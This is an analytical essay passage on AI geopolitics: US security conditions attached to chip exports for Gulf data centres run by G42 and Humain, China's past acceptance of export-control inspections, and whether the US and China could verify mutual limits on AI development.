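Authoritarian governments in the Gulf have already accepted American conditions on their AI data centres. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on security terms that the American and Emirati governments helped negotiate. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother, so the conditions applied to a company close to the centre of the regime.

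A much larger deal followed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced a campus where American companies would operate data centres. The campus would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to keep the technology from reaching others. They also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as their own.

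In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to G42 and as many to Humain, a Saudi state company whose chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. American rules from 2024 give some idea of what it can ask for. They let a foreign data centre apply for standing permission to import AI chips if it accepts security conditions, including visits by American officials.

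American chips were a strong incentive, since neither monarchy could build leading AI without them. The United States could also punish cheating easily, by stopping further deliveries if a company broke the terms. China has alternatives to American chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build up their own supply. China used to ask for looser chip controls as a condition of AI talks, but an adviser to its government now thinks it may no longer need to, because Chinese laboratories have released several impressive models since April. An offer of chips could still tempt China, which by one estimate has only a seventh of America's computing power, but it could refuse more easily than the Emirates could.

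The monarchies also depend on the United States for their defence, and both host American forces, so their rulers have less reason to fear that an American visitor is helping someone to overthrow them. The announced conditions concern where chips go, who uses them and how well companies guard them, and do not require a ruler to reveal whom his security services are watching. The deals suggest that hereditary rulers will accept foreign conditions even on companies their families control, if the reward is large, the inspecting country protects them and the regime's secrets stay hidden. None of the announced terms limits what AI may do without human supervision, so the deals are evidence about access but not about whether rulers would agree to restrain AI.

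China has accepted foreign inspections under pressure. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would blacklist foreign companies whose governments kept blocking American checks on how they used imported technology. The Chinese commerce ministry, which had often delayed these checks, then arranged a number of them, and that December the department took about two dozen Chinese companies off its list of firms it could not verify. China gained no right to inspect American companies in return. The visits were brief and to ordinary businesses, but the inspectors were officials of China's main rival.

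### What sceptics and optimists are waiting for

Sceptics such as Trachtenberg expect no meaningful agreement while the governments of China and Russia remain as they are. The reposted article is pessimistic for more practical reasons. It describes China as resisting negotiations wherever it believes it is behind, and suspecting that American talk of safety is a way to keep it behind.

Optimists point out that cooperation can start small. Kelly and colleagues, of an American think tank, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the new crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stable relations "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Abiri, the legal scholar whose article appeared in Caixin,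 suggests the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose such duties on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors, though each would then have to trust the other's word that it had done so.

The disagreement is partly about which conditions would have to change, and how soon they could.

If China is reluctant to accept limits because it is behind, its reluctance should ease as its models and chips catch up, just as Soviet reluctance to limit missiles eased as the Soviet Union caught up. But the United States also has to agree, and Trump wants to stay ahead. Both governments might want limits at the same time only when neither expects to win. They would have to recognise that moment even though each hides how advanced its best systems are.

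In the numerical example, a serious accident could raise the ruler's estimate of the danger from 2 to 10 per cent and lead a ruler who had refused checks to accept them. Chernobyl helped convince Soviet leaders that secrecy was dangerous, but the COVID-19 outbreak made Chinese leaders less willing to let foreigners investigate. An accident's effect may therefore depend on where it happens. An American accident would give China more reason to demand checks on American laboratories, but not to open its own.

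Inspectors could count chips and confirm training runs at commercial data centres but stay out of those that belong to the security services. A ruler would accept this much more readily than inspections that could expose political secrets. But it would leave unchecked the systems that most worry his rival, because armies and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to give AI more freedom and to hide it. The United States would want the same exemption for its own agencies, so the two governments might agree on it quite easily. Inspectors could then verify the limits on companies, but the limits on everything else would rest on unverified promises.
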